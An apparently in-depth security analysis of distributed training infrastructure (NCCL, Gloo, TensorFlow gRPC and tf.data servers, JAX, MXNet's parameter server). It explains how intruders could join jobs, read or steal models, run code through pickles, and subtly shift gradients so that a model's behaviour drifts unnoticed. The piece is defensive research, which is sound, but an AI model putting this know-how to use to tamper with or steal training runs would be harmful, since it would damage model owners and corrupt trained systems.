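Once the ranks have found each other through a store such as TCPStore, NCCL or Gloo opens the connections that carry gradients between them. By default, neither library encrypts these connections or verifies who is at the other end. An intruder could stop the job, copy the model or change what it learns. Running code on the job's machines is harder, because the receiver only does arithmetic on the numbers a collective operation delivers. An attacker would need a bug in how the library handles memory, or a program that unpickles the data it receives.

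### How NCCL connects the ranks

NCCL calls a group of ranks that run collective operations together a communicator. The ranks form one in five steps:

1. One rank, usually rank 0, creates a "unique ID". NCCL picks one of the machine's network interfaces, listens there on any free port, and writes the address and port into the ID. In the older code that *Initialization and Generation of ncclUniqueId* walks through, the ID contains nothing else. Newer versions add a random 64-bit number.
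2. The application passes the ID to the other ranks. As NVIDIA's *Setup* explains, NCCL has no launcher of its own and relies on the application for this. PyTorch normally leaves the ID in TCPStore.
3. Each rank connects over TCP to the address in the ID and sends its own address. Older code reproduced by InfoQ has a thread on rank 0 that accepts these connections and collects the addresses.
4. The ranks connect to their neighbours, still over TCP, and exchange the details they need to plan their rings and trees.
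5. The ranks open separate connections for the gradients. NCCL prefers RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which a network card writes into another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. If the hardware doesn't support RDMA, NCCL uses TCP sockets.

Step 5 may come later than the others. Since version 2.22.3, NCCL has opened each connection only when a collective operation first needs it, according to GitLink's *Commit Graph*, a copy of NVIDIA's change log. A job can therefore open new ports after training has begun.

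NCCL restricts where it listens more than TCPStore does. In the walk-through's code, the socket from step 1 accepts connections only on the chosen interface's address. According to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, NCCL favours interfaces whose names start with "ib", for InfiniBand, and uses the loopback interface or Docker's internal ones only if it has no alternative. On a machine with one public and one private Ethernet connection, this rule could still select the public one. An operator can prevent that by naming the private interface in `NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME`.

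NCCL also opens ports for monitoring. Its monitoring threads, which are on by default, exchange messages over plain TCP and detect crashed or hung processes. According to NVIDIA, they also accept queries on port 28028, but only from programs on the same machine. On a shared machine, those may include other users' programs. The responses describe the state of the job, such as missing ranks, and not the model.

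### What the magic value proves

When a rank accepts a TCP connection, it reads a 64-bit number, called a magic value, from the other side and compares it with its own. *Environment Variables*, in the manual for RCCL (AMD's version of NCCL), describes two kinds of magic value. The connections in steps 3 and 4 use a separate value for each communicator. The sockets that set up the data connections in step 5 use a value built into the software, unless the operator chooses another.

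The check probably began as a defence against network scanners, programs that try every port they can find to see which respond. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.16.2*, from late 2022, lists sockets that are "more resistant to network scanners". It doesn't mention the magic value, but checking one would have this effect. In May 2025, version 2.27.3 made a rank go back to waiting if it could not read the magic value from a new connection. These changes suggest that stray connections had been disrupting real jobs, probably without anyone intending harm, so blocking a job is the harm with the best evidence.

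The number also authenticates a peer only if a stranger couldn't know it. The built-in value is public, like the fixed number in TCPStore's handshake. AMD suggests replacing it with the job number from Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on shared clusters, but Slurm shows job numbers to other users by default. A job number is good enough for AMD's stated purpose, which is to reduce "accidental cross-talk" between unrelated jobs that share machines and ports.

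The random number is much harder to guess. It has about 18 quintillion possible values, so an attacker making a million guesses a second would need roughly 290,000 years on average. But the attacker may not need to guess, because the number is part of the unique ID, and in a PyTorch job any TCPStore client can read that ID. Each rank also sends the number unencrypted when it connects, so anyone who captures one connection can reuse the number in another.

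Every rank uses the same number, so even if it stays secret, it shows at most that a peer has seen the ID. It can't identify the peer as rank 1, rank 5 or an intruder. The random value is therefore a weak shared password, and the built-in value only keeps jobs apart. NVIDIA seems to agree, since its recent optional encryption for NCCL's TCP connections authenticates peers with a separate secret key, and NVIDIA leaves it to the application to protect the exchange of IDs.

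An attacker who has the ID could connect to rank 0 early and claim to be rank 1. If the claim succeeds, the attacker takes rank 1's place in the ring. If rank 0 detects two processes with the same number, the job will probably fail to start. The attacker would need little special software, because NCCL is open source and they could run it themselves. This follows from the design, whereas the trouble with scanners seems to have happened in practice.

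### Gloo relies on the store

Gloo has no equivalent of the unique ID. According to Gloo's *Rendezvous*, the ranks normally find each other through keys in a shared store, as described earlier for TCPStore. With the TCP transport, the keys hold the IP address and port of each rank's listening socket.

According to PyTorch's description, Gloo can connect every machine to all the others or only to some of them, since a ring needs connections only between neighbours. PyTorch connects them all, which takes 28 connections for eight ranks. Each connection depends on an address from the store.

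The guide to Gloo mentions no password or other check on a peer at any of these steps. It suggests adding a prefix to the keys when several jobs share a server running Redis, a widely used key-value store, because any process that uses the server can access all the keys. The prefix keeps jobs from accidentally overwriting each other's keys, but a stranger can read or write prefixed keys just as easily.

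How hard it is to redirect a Gloo connection therefore depends on which store the job uses. PyTorch normally uses TCPStore, where any client can replace an address. Gloo can also keep the keys in files on a shared disk, where file permissions could keep other users out, though the guide presents this option mainly for testing. Jobs that already use MPI, an older system for communication between processes, can exchange the addresses through it and need no separate store. In all these cases, anyone who can reach the listening sockets can still connect to them.

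Gloo also has an encrypted transport, but PyTorch includes it only if Gloo was built with it, according to Debian's copy of the PyTorch source file *GlooDeviceFactory.cpp*.

### Reading one link of the ring

An eavesdropper can learn most of what a job computes by watching only part of the network. Hu and colleagues describe NCCL's ring all-reduce. With eight ranks, NCCL splits the gradient array into eight segments. In the first half, partial sums travel around the ring, and each rank adds its own numbers before passing them on. In the second half, the finished sums circulate and each rank copies them.

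In the simplest case, a single ring, each link carries seven partial sums and then seven finished ones. Someone watching one link can read seven eighths of the final result exactly. For the remaining eighth, the most complete sum they see lacks one rank's contribution. An intruder who has taken a rank's place receives the whole result, as every rank does.

To reconstruct the model from the gradients, the eavesdropper also needs the starting weights and the update rule. Rank 0 sends out the weights at the start of the job. An eavesdropper who missed that may still succeed if the team is adapting a published model, because anyone can download the starting weights.

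NVIDIA states that NCCL does not encrypt network traffic by default, so an attacker with access to the traffic can read it without decrypting it. To get that access, an outsider who can only open a connection to a port would first have to join the job or take over a machine that the traffic passes through.

### One altered gradient among eight

Suppose that eight ranks have each computed a gradient of 0.1 for one weight. The all-reduce adds the eight numbers and divides by eight, so every rank receives 0.1. If an attacker changes one contribution to 100, the mean becomes

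(7 × 0.1 + 100) / 8 = 100.7 / 8 ≈ 12.59

which is about 126 times too large. With the simplest update rule and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves by about 0.126 instead of 0.001.

The result also depends on when the change happens. A change during the first half of the ring operation goes into the sum and reaches every rank, while one during the second half reaches only the ranks further along the ring, because the earlier ones have already copied the correct sum.

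| What the attacker changes | What the ranks receive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 on all eight |
| One contribution, from 0.1 to 100 | 12.59 on all eight |
| One contribution, from 0.1 to 0.18 | 0.11 on all eight |
| The finished sum, from 0.8 to 100.7, on its way to the last two ranks | 0.1 on six ranks, 12.59 on two |

Only in the last case would comparing weights between ranks reveal the change, because the copies of the model no longer match.

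NCCL has no defence of its own against such a change. Two of its three data formats include a small flag with each piece of data. Hu and colleagues explain that the receiver uses this flag to tell when the data is ready. The flag does not show whether the data was altered after it was sent.

A jump to 12.59 would be easy to spot if anyone recorded that weight's gradient, and some common optimizers would reduce its effect. Adam, which is popular for training language models, divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. If the gradient had been 0.1 for a long time, the first update after the jump would be about 3.3 times the normal size with Adam's usual settings, rather than 126 times. Many teams also limit the overall size of the gradient.

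### Why a small change is harder to notice

An attacker who adds 0.08 to one of eight contributions at every step raises the mean from 0.1 to 0.11. Adam and gradient clipping would process the altered mean like any ordinary gradient.

Real gradients are noisy because each rank works on different examples. If the contributions vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of eight has a standard deviation of 0.2/√8, or about 0.07. The attacker's shift of 0.01 is a seventh of that, so no single step looks suspicious.

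The shift accumulates over time, while the noise largely cancels out. Over 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and the simplest update rule, the shift moves the weight by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The noise typically moves it by about 0.01 × 0.07 × √10,000 = 0.07.

In practice the weight would not keep drifting like this. As it moves away from its best value, the honest gradients begin to point the other way, and the drift stops once their mean reaches −0.01. A weight that strongly affects the training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) would hardly move before this happens, while one that has little effect could move a long way. A patient attacker therefore has the most freedom to change behaviour that the training loss barely measures, which is also where the team is least likely to look.

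A team could detect the change by rerunning a step from a checkpoint on isolated machines, with the same data, and comparing the gradients. A 10% shift would normally stand out from rounding differences. But the team would need a reason to suspect an attack, and an engineer who found strange gradients would reasonably suspect a bug or a faulty GPU first. NVIDIA released fixes for data-corruption bugs with NCCL 2.18.3 in 2023, and again with *NCCL Release 2.31.2*.

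These figures are calculations of what is possible, not measurements of an attack on a real training job. To produce a particular behaviour, an attacker would also have to work out which weights to shift and in which direction. Ruining the model would take much less knowledge.

### Writing straight into another machine's memory

With RDMA, a rank lets its peers write into part of its memory. In the version of NCCL that Hu and colleagues studied, each pair of ranks has one connection for gradients and another for short "clear to send" messages. The receiver uses the second connection to send the address of a buffer and a remote key. The sender's network card then writes the gradients into that buffer, and the receiver's card checks the key before accepting them.

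Like the magic value, the remote key shows only that a peer has learned a number, not who the peer is. An attacker who captured a clear-to-send message would have both the address and the key. To use them, the attacker would also have to forge packets that appear to belong to the existing connection, because the card checks the connection's number and the order of the packets. These checks are meant to keep traffic in order and involve no secret that only the real sender could use.

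A forged write could change gradients in the buffer without any program on the receiving machine handling the packet. If the network card and the GPU are close enough in the machine, NCCL has the card write directly into GPU memory. This traffic normally bypasses the operating system's firewall, so rules that protect the job's TCP ports do not protect its RDMA connections. NCCL's optional encryption does not cover them either.

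The key gives access only to memory that NCCL has registered for transfers, so a forged write would more likely corrupt gradients than take over the program. To use the key, an attacker must also be able to send packets on the RDMA network, for example from another machine in the same cluster. Someone who can reach only the job's TCP ports cannot use the key directly.

On InfiniBand, administrators can divide the network into partitions, and machines in different partitions cannot exchange data. AMD's manual describes settings for choosing which partition the library uses. By default, the library uses the first partition in the machine's list. If administrators have put every machine in the same partition, partitioning does not isolate any of them from the others.

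Hu and colleagues studied performance and did not attempt an attack. Their account shows what an attacker would need to learn and forge, but not how hard that would be on a particular network card.

### When the numbers are a pickle

Controlling every number in an all-reduce does not by itself let an attacker choose a function for the receiver to run, but there are two ways around this limit.

The first is a memory bug. In the code that InfoQ reproduces, each start-up message begins with its length. The receiver must check that the message fits in the memory it has set aside, or a long one could overwrite neighbouring memory. Attackers can sometimes use such mistakes to run code, but a crash is more common.

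NVIDIA's developers have fixed several memory bugs in NCCL, the general kind of bug that an attacker would need. Version 2.23.4 fixed a "stack smash", in which a program overwrites the memory that records where to continue after a function ends. Version 2.26.2 fixed a case in which NCCL released the same memory twice after a failed start. Version 2.27.3 fixed memory corruption that could follow a failed monitoring connection. The last is the most relevant here because it involves the network, but GitLink's copy of the log does not indicate that a stranger could trigger any of the three, let alone use one to run code.

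The second way uses PyTorch's object collectives and does not require a bug. These operations exchange pickled Python objects, such as settings or evaluation results. PyTorch sends the pickle's bytes as an array through an ordinary collective operation, and the receiver unpickles them. NCCL or Gloo moves these bytes exactly as it would move gradients and cannot detect that they contain instructions.

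How far an attack spreads depends on the operation. When every rank shares an object with all the others, each rank unpickles what the others sent, so one intruder among eight ranks could run code on the other seven. In a broadcast, only one rank supplies the object, but if the ranks are arranged in a ring, the others pass the data along, and an intruder in the middle could replace it for every rank further on.

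As with vLLM's cache transfers, one small object that the ranks exchange at the start can open a training job to remote code execution, even if the job sends almost all its data as plain numbers.

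## TensorFlow's gRPC servers

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, includes a server that runs computations for anyone who connects to it. Anyone who can reach its port has roughly the same power as someone who can reach a PyTorch RPC port, because TensorFlow's own operations can read and write files and use the network. This is true even though clients do not send the server pickles and it runs only operations that come with TensorFlow or that its owner has added.

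### The server and its address list

An engineer starts the server with `tf.train.Server`, which newer versions of TensorFlow call `tf.distribute.Server`. Each process in a training job starts one, and a cluster description tells the servers where to find each other. For a small job with one parameter server, it might contain these entries:

| Role | Number | Address |
|---|---|---|
| worker | 0 | 10.0.0.5:2222 |
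| worker | 1 | 10.0.0.6:2222 |
| ps (parameter server) | 0 | 10.0.0.7:2222 |

TensorFlow's documentation calls each role a "job" and each process a "task", so one training job contains several of TensorFlow's "jobs".

The cluster description does not limit who may connect. According to TensorFlow's current security policy, the server accepts connections from anywhere. The description would also be a poor list of permitted peers because it can be incomplete. LostTech's *Type ClusterSpec*, a copy of TensorFlow's documentation, explains that an engineer can omit some addresses so that a server can start without every other worker's address. The client that controls the training need not be listed either.

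TensorFlow's *tf.distribute.Server* lists settings for the cluster description, the server's role and number, the protocol, computation options, and whether to start at once, but none for a password, key or certificate. After starting the server, a process with nothing else to do can call `join`, which waits for the server to shut down. In the current version `join` never returns, so the port stays open until someone ends the process.

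### From connection to result

TensorFlow can represent a computation as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and the connections between nodes show which results feed into which operations. A client builds the graph and has the servers run it.

Every server offers two services over gRPC, Google's RPC system. One, the master, takes requests from clients, and the other, the worker, carries out the computations. Whichever server the client connects to acts as the master, as 罗西的思考 (2022) explains in *[源码解析] TensorFlow 分布式环境(2)*, a Chinese walk-through of the source code. The comments in TensorFlow's *master_service.proto* (2016) and TensorFlow's *worker_service.proto* (2016) show how a session proceeds:

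1. The client calls `CreateSession`, usually with a graph, and the master returns a handle that identifies the session. The client can add nodes later with `ExtendSession`.
2. The client calls `RunStep`. It supplies any input values and names the results it wants back.
3. The master assigns each node to a device, which may be on another machine, and adds nodes that carry data between machines.
4. Each worker registers its part of the graph and runs it when the master tells it to. Workers fetch intermediate results from each other with `RecvTensor`.
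5. The master returns the requested results. In training, the client typically repeats `RunStep` many times and might stop once the loss is low enough.
6. The client calls `CloseSession`, and the master frees the session's memory and other resources.

The handle does not keep strangers out, since anyone who connects can create a session and receive a new one.

A stranger also needs to reach only one server. In the example above, suppose worker 0 has both a public and a private address, while the other two machines are only on the private network. The stranger connects to worker 0, which passes parts of the stranger's graph to the other machines as it would for a legitimate client. A firewall that blocks outside access to those two machines therefore doesn't stop the stranger from running operations on them.

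The master service has other methods that an intruder could use. `ListDevices` returns the processors available to the master. `Reset` closes all sessions, so an intruder could interrupt training with a single request and without sending a graph.

### A graph that reads a file

The first example in *Distributed TensorFlow*, a copy of an old guide, uses a graph whose single node holds a short greeting. The client requests that node's value, and the server returns the greeting.

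Adding a second node lets the graph read a file. Suppose the first node now holds the path of the file that stores the machine's name. The second node is TensorFlow's standard file-reading operation, which takes a path and outputs the file's contents. When the client requests the second node's output, it receives the name of the machine that ran the node, because the operation reads from that machine's disk rather than the client's.

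This graph is harmless, and ordinary jobs do much the same thing when they load training images. With a different path, it would return any other file that the server's process is allowed to open, which could include a checkpoint or the storage key that a training process often has.

According to an older version of TensorFlow's security policy, besides reading files, a graph can write files, send and receive data over the network, and start other processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. TensorFlow's developers advise users to assume that anyone who supplies a graph can run arbitrary code.

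A TensorFlow graph refers to code by name, as a pickle does, but it can name only TensorFlow operations. This restriction does not help much because the permitted operations are so powerful. TensorFlow sends graphs as protocol buffers, a data format that, unlike pickle, has no instruction to call a function during loading. The danger therefore comes when the server runs the graph.

The comment on `Reset` implies that one session's computations can affect another's through shared resources on the servers. An attacker's graph could therefore probably read or overwrite a running job's weights without accessing any files, if it referred to the weights by the right names.

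TensorFlow's developers considered letting a server accept only a few safe operations. They thought this was possible in theory but still recommended a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. One difficulty is that legitimate jobs also need to read files, so a list of permitted operations that let them run might also allow the graph above. Another is that a graph can contain both a harmless branch and an unsafe one, with one of the model's stored values determining which runs. Someone who could change only that value could trigger the unsafe branch, even if an honest engineer had written the graph.

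ModelServer, a separate program that runs finished TensorFlow models for users, also has no built-in authentication by default. However, its operator chooses the graphs in advance, and clients can supply only the inputs. TensorFlow's developers thought that an operator could safely expose ModelServer to an untrusted network after carefully auditing those graphs. The operator of a `tf.train.Server` can't do such an audit because clients supply the graphs.

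### The newer ways to train

Many TensorFlow users use `tf.distribute`, a set of ready-made strategies for spreading training over several machines, instead of writing sessions themselves. Jobs that use `ParameterServerStrategy` are likely to run the server described above, because their workers and parameter servers have to wait for instructions from another process.

Strategies without parameter servers may also use part of the gRPC server. Processes agree on the details of a collective operation through two of the worker service's methods, `CompleteGroup` and `CompleteInstance`. To find out whether a job has opened such a port, an operator should check the ports on the job's machines, because the training script may contain no reference to a server.

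### Input data from other machines

The tf.data service, which Google released as open source in 2020, opens further ports. It moves the preparation of training data, such as decompressing and cropping images, from machines with expensive processors to cheaper ones. Audibert, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *tf.data service*, found that this made training about 32 times as fast on average and cut its cost by a factor of 26 for jobs that had been waiting for data. The service works with PyTorch and JAX as well as TensorFlow, so its ports can also appear in jobs that use neither TensorFlow's training servers nor its strategies.

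The service has a dispatcher and a group of workers. A client sends the dispatcher a graph that describes where the data is and how to prepare it. The dispatcher passes the graph to all the workers, which read the data from storage and process it. The client then collects the finished batches from the workers. All of this communication uses gRPC by default.

Anyone who can reach the dispatcher could therefore register a graph, and the workers would run it with their own access to storage. According to TensorFlow's *Module*, the guide to the service, in version 2.6 the service does not support graphs that call Python functions, and a graph can use custom operations only if the servers loaded them at startup. Neither limit stops a graph from reading files, which the service needs for its ordinary work.

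TensorFlow's *tf.data.experimental.service.DispatcherConfig* lists nine settings for the dispatcher, and none is for credentials. One takes a list of worker addresses, which is used to divide the data among a fixed set of workers, not to control access. By default, the dispatcher listens on any free port, so an attacker would have to find the port first, but a firewall rule that blocks one port would not protect the dispatcher.

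The design leaves room for several attacks besides running a graph:

- A stranger could register as a worker. If the dispatcher accepted it, clients would learn its address and request batches from it, and it could send them altered training data.
- A stranger could take real training data. Clients can share one stream of batches by using the same name for it, and when the service splits the data among them, each example goes to at most one client. If a stranger who knew the name joined eight honest clients and read at the same speed, it would receive a ninth of the examples, and the honest clients would never see them.
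- A stranger's graph could survive a restart. If the operator has turned on fault tolerance, the dispatcher records registered graphs and unfinished work on disk and restores them when it starts again.

These attacks follow from how the service works, but Audibert and colleagues did not test them. Their results suggest that a team might not notice the missing ninth. They found that letting the service skip some examples generally had a negligible effect on accuracy, because production datasets are so large.

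They also report that Google dedicates each machine with expensive processors to a single training job, but runs the tf.data workers on machines shared with other programs. A team that copies this arrangement may isolate its training machines and still leave the servers that read its data running alongside other people's software.

### Encryption, and what Google counts as a vulnerability

gRPC supports TLS, but a program that uses gRPC has to turn it on. JRH, in *is tls supported in distributed tensorflow grpc communication*, a question on a programming forum, asked whether TensorFlow did so. From the code of version 1.14 that sets the server's credentials, JRH thought that it did not, but nobody replied. One user's reading of an old version is weak evidence. It does agree with TensorFlow's current policy, according to which the default server sends messages unencrypted and has no authorization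 protocol. The word "default" leaves open that someone could build TensorFlow with a secure channel, but an operator who has not done so should assume that there is none.

Google is unlikely to treat any of this as a flaw. TensorFlow's developers now accept a report as a vulnerability only if the problem arises in a use they describe as safe, and they reserve `tf.train.Server` for internal communication. Under their older policy, for example, a file-writing operation that wrote a file was working correctly, but a matrix multiplication that let someone run arbitrary code was a vulnerability. The file-reading graph above involves no vulnerability under either policy, so an operator can't expect a security update to stop it.

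### JAX's coordination service

JAX, another Google framework for machine learning, also has a gRPC service that a job's processes use to coordinate. It is more like PyTorch's TCPStore than `tf.train.Server`. *jax distributed walkthrough* (2025) shows from the source code that when a program calls `jax.distributed.initialize`, process 0 starts the service and the processes connect to it as clients.

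The service includes a key-value store. *PJRT Plugin to Accelerate Machine Learning* (Google Open Source Blog, 2024) says that JAX gives the software for NVIDIA GPUs access to the store, which the software uses to identify the job's GPUs. According to a description of a code change on SemanticDiff, the processes also use the store to exchange NCCL's unique ID. An intruder could use that ID to try to join the job's collective operations.

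According to the method list on pkg.go.dev, clients can delete keys and wait at or cancel barriers. They can also read a whole directory of keys at once, unlike clients of TCPStore in PyTorch 2.6. Any client the service accepts could therefore find the NCCL ID without knowing which key JAX stores it under.

JAX's documentation warns that on machines with several network interfaces, the service may need to listen on more than one. An operator who therefore lets it listen on all of them should check, as with TCPStore, whether any has a public address.

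## MXNet's parameter server

The Apache Software Foundation retired MXNet in 2023. In a distributed MXNet job, a worker usually sends the servers their update rule as a pickle, so anyone who can pose as a worker can run code on the servers. Even without sending code, an intruder could copy the model or set its weights to chosen values by using the same requests as a legitimate worker. Several newer systems share parts of this design, though most have less reason to send the pickle.

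### From registration to the first update

MXNet's distributed mode uses ps-lite, a small open-source library for parameter servers. According to *Parameter Hub* (2018), the messages travel over TCP through ZeroMQ, a general messaging library. Besides its workers and servers, each job has a single scheduler, which introduces these processes to each other. Apache MXNet's *Distributed Training in MXNet* and ps-lite's *How To* show how a job gets going:

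1. The engineer or a launch script starts each process with five settings: its role, the scheduler's address and port, and the numbers of servers and workers to expect. None of these is a secret.
2. Each server and worker reports its own address and port to the scheduler, which assigns it a number.
3. Once the expected processes have reported, the scheduler sends all of them the full list of addresses, and they connect to each other directly.
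4. The workers supply the starting weights. If several supply a value for the same weights, only the one from the worker with rank 0 counts.
5. Each worker pulls the current weights, computes gradients on a batch of examples and pushes them to the servers.
6. The servers update the weights, and the job returns to step 5.

Each array of weights has a key, and MXNet distributes the arrays among the servers. By default, it puts an array of fewer than a million numbers on one randomly chosen server and splits a larger array across all the servers.

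In the mode called `dist_sync`, a server waits for every worker's gradient before it updates a weight. In `dist_async`, it applies each gradient as soon as it arrives. For both, ps-lite's *Overview* gives the same update rule as Li and colleagues, without the penalty term. Suppose that a weight is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.01, and three workers push gradients of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. In `dist_sync` mode the new weight is

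0.5 − 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.494

In `dist_async` mode, the weight moves to 0.498, then 0.497, then 0.494. The result is the same here only because the gradients are the same. In a real asynchronous job, a worker may compute its gradient from a weight that other workers have already changed.

### How the optimizer reaches the servers

The servers need an optimizer for step 6, and they have to get it from a worker because of how MXNet starts up. A server runs the same training script as the workers, but it becomes a server at the line that imports MXNet. In Apache MXNet's *Source code for mxnet.kvstore.kvstore_server*, the process then handles requests until the server stops, and exits, so it never reaches the later line where the script chooses an optimizer.

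According to Apache MXNet's *Source code for mxnet.kvstore.kvstore*, when a worker calls `kvstore.set_optimizer`, the function pickles the optimizer and sends it to all the servers as command number 0. Each server unpickles whatever arrives under that number and installs the result as its update rule. This code reads the command's number and content but doesn't check who sent it. As with PyTorch RPC, code in a malicious pickle would run while the pickle was loading.

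Apache MXNet's developers acknowledge this in the security advice mentioned earlier, where they describe the server as "trusting the sender (worker)".

MXNet can also run with servers that only add up the gradients and leave the update to the workers. Workers in this mode do not need to call `set_optimizer`, but the servers are still unsafe because the code that handles command 0 does not check which mode the job is using.

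For most jobs, the pickle was convenient but unnecessary. An engineer using Gluon, MXNet's simpler programming interface, picks a standard optimizer by giving its name and a few numbers, such as the learning rate. A plain text message could have carried those to the servers. Only a custom optimizer would have needed more, and even then the servers must already have its code, because a pickle refers to code by name.

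An attacker who compromises the servers can easily compromise the whole job. By default, MXNet's launch script starts as many servers as workers. If there are also as many machines as workers, each machine runs one server and one worker, so the machines that unpickle the optimizer also have the GPUs and the training data. MXNet's instructions for launching a job over SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines, call for machines that can connect to each other without a password. An intruder who runs code on one machine may then be able to log in to the others.

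### Getting in as a false worker

An attacker has limited time to register a false worker. According to a reply in the MXNet forum thread *Is it still possible to add worker node during training?*, the scheduler accepts no new processes once the expected number have joined. The false worker would therefore have to register before the last legitimate one, which would then be unable to join.

That limit applies to the scheduler, but a stranger who arrived later could try to connect directly to a server, as an honest worker does after step 3. This would probably work, because ps-lite's public source code shows how to imitate its messages and MXNet has no built-in way for the machines in a job to authenticate each other.

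According to NIST's *CVE-2018-1281 Detail* (2018), MXNet versions before 1.0.0 also ignored the address that the operator had chosen for the scheduler and listened on every network interface. Someone who entered 127.0.0.1 to try out a job on one computer therefore opened the port to the whole network. PyTorch's TCPStore also listens on every interface by default, which its developers defend as intentional, but MXNet's developers treated the behavior as a security bug and fixed it. The release notes reproduced in PyUp's *Safety vulnerability ID* list the fix along with a new document on security best practices.

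The CVE record describes only the scheduler's address, but the servers, not the scheduler, unpickle commands. MXNet often uses the first available interface for a job's data, which on some machines is the public one. An operator can choose another with `DMLC_INTERFACE`, but should then check which ports are open, because this setting may not close the rest.

### Copying the model and steering it

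A false worker could copy the model with ordinary pull requests. The scheduler's list gives it every server's address, so it needs only the keys, which are numbers or short names. In MXNet's usual form of training, each worker holds a complete copy of the model and pulls fresh weights before every batch, so the false worker's requests would look like any other worker's. It could wait until training was nearly over and copy the almost finished model. Because MXNet sends its data in plain text, someone who can capture the traffic could also copy the model without joining.

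If the servers use the simple rule above, an attacker can move a weight from *w* to any chosen value *w*\* by pushing the gradient (*w* − *w*\*)/η, where η is the learning rate. Changing the weight in the example from 0.5 to 2 takes a gradient of (0.5 − 2)/0.01 = −150. The table shows what happens in `dist_sync` mode if the attacker has taken the third worker's place and the other two push 0.2 and 0.1 as before.

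| What the third worker pushes | Sum of the gradients | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, the honest gradient | 0.6 | 0.494 |
| −150 | −149.7 | 1.997 |
| Nothing | The server keeps waiting | 0.5 |

The attacker misses the target by only 0.003 without knowing the other gradients, because they are tiny compared with the attacker's. In `dist_async` mode the push would hit 2 exactly, unless another worker's gradient arrived just before it. An attacker who did not know the learning rate could push a small gradient in that mode and pull the weight to see how far it moved. More complicated optimizers make a target value harder to hit, and a large jump is easier to spot than a small, steady push, as with altered gradients in an all-reduce.

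MXNet's optional gradient compression, meant to save bandwidth, might accidentally limit the damage. Workers compress each gradient to one of three values, for example −0.5, 0 or 0.5, so a single compressed push could move the weight by at most 0.005. This would be a fragile defence, because a server might also accept uncompressed gradients and workers set up the compression by sending the servers another command.

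An intruder could also sabotage training with a standard optimizer. The server installs whatever it receives under command 0, so an optimizer with a learning rate of zero would stop the model from learning while the job appeared to run normally. Restricting the servers to a list of safe optimizers would block malicious code but would not prevent this attack.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) assumes that some servers and workers may behave arbitrarily, work together and overhear the honest workers' gradients. Its design keeps copies of the parameter server on several machines, at least four if one may be hostile. MXNet's servers each hold a different part of the model, so if one sends false weights, workers have no other server's copy to check them against.

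Stopping a job is the easiest attack. Apache MXNet's *Reporting a security vulnerability* warns that anyone on the same network could crash the scheduler or the servers by flooding them with data. A false worker in a `dist_sync` job could make every other worker wait just by pushing nothing, as in the last row of the table. Workers can also send a command that stops a server.

### What remains of the design

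MXNet will not change because the project has been retired. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache MXNet* dates the retirement to September 2023 and the project's move to the Attic, the foundation's archive of retired projects, to February 2024. The code repository has been read-only since November 2023. A team that still uses MXNet has to change the code itself or follow the developers' old advice to train on a private network and allow only the connections the job needs.

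ByteDance's training system, BytePS, is the system most closely related to MXNet. The BytePS team explains in *BytePS-MXNet Integration*, an undated Apache MXNet proposal, that BytePS largely reuses ps-lite and MXNet's server code. At that time, a BytePS server was a modified copy of MXNet, even when the workers ran PyTorch or TensorFlow, so a team could have had MXNet's server code on its network without choosing MXNet.

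BytePS has less use for the pickled optimizer, though. *A Unified Architecture for Accelerating Distributed DNN Training in Heterogeneous GPU/CPU Clusters*, the paper that introduced BytePS, splits the optimizer's work and assigns gradient summation, which every optimizer needs, to a separate service. A server that only sums gradients doesn't need an update rule. The old code for command 0 may still be present, and an operator would have to check the installed version to find out.

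GeoMX, a training system that uses MXNet's programming interface, is more likely to still use the pickle. According to its instructions, one worker still calls `set_optimizer` on a distributed store.

Recommendation models are the main reason parameter servers are still in use. As OpenMLSys' *Parameter Server* explains, a server can hold a large embedding table and send only the few entries each request needs. PaddlePaddle's *Training of Models with Large Scale Sparse Features* describes this arrangement for hundreds of millions of features in an older version of PaddlePaddle, Baidu's framework. *DL2* (2019) lists both PaddlePaddle and MXNet as frameworks built around parameter servers, but this doesn't show that PaddlePaddle's servers trust any client that connects, as MXNet's do.

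The evidence is better for MindSpore, a framework from Huawei. *Parameter Server Training*, from an early version of MindSpore's documentation, names ps-lite as the basis of its parameter server. By version 1.5, *Parameter Server Mode* credited the communication to MindSpore's own core, so ps-lite's code may be gone, but the design still had a scheduler, servers and workers, and still used push and pull. The documentation for version 2.4.1 still covers *Parameter Server* for large embedding tables. MindSpore's security advice is to run distributed training on GPUs only on an isolated cluster network, which is essentially what MXNet's developers asked for.

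The pattern has also returned in reinforcement learning. In PSRL's *Parameter Server*, training processes push new weights to a central store. Other processes, which generate text for the model to learn from, pull the weights as needed. The store receives finished weights rather than gradients, so it needs no optimizer. If a stranger could connect to it, the obvious risks would be that they could steal the model or replace its weights.

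Sending pickles between processes that trust each other is also common outside parameter servers. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree library, has a function that broadcasts Python objects to all workers as pickles. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* notes that the library does not use this function internally during training, and leaves it to users to keep others from tampering with the network. Horovod, which spreads training over many machines by all-reduce, has a key-value server that anyone can write to, and its workers unpickle what they read from it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31234* (2026), this flaw affects versions up to 0.28.1. The flaw received a CVE record in May 2026, more than two years after MXNet's retirement.

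## Vulnerability or documented behaviour: the "trusted network only" position compared

Horovod has a CVE record for unpickling data from unauthenticated senders. PyTorch RPC does the same, but Huntr withdrew both of the CVE records it had issued for that framework. An attacker gains about the same power in either case. Whether a record is upheld seems to depend largely on whether the developers and the record's issuer regard an open port as a flaw or as a documented property of software meant for a trusted network. On such a network, the operator assumes that every machine and user able to connect is friendly.

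With default settings, the main systems described so far compare as follows:

| System | What a stranger who reaches it can do | Does it check peers? | Does it encrypt traffic? | What the developers promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch RPC | Run code | No | No | Nothing outside a trusted network |
| PyTorch TCPStore | Read, change and delete keys; run code only if another program unpickles a value | No, apart from a public number | No | Nothing outside a trusted network |
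| NCCL | Possibly join the job with a stolen ID, then read and alter gradients | Only by a number that all ranks share | No, but it can for TCP | The application must protect the ID |
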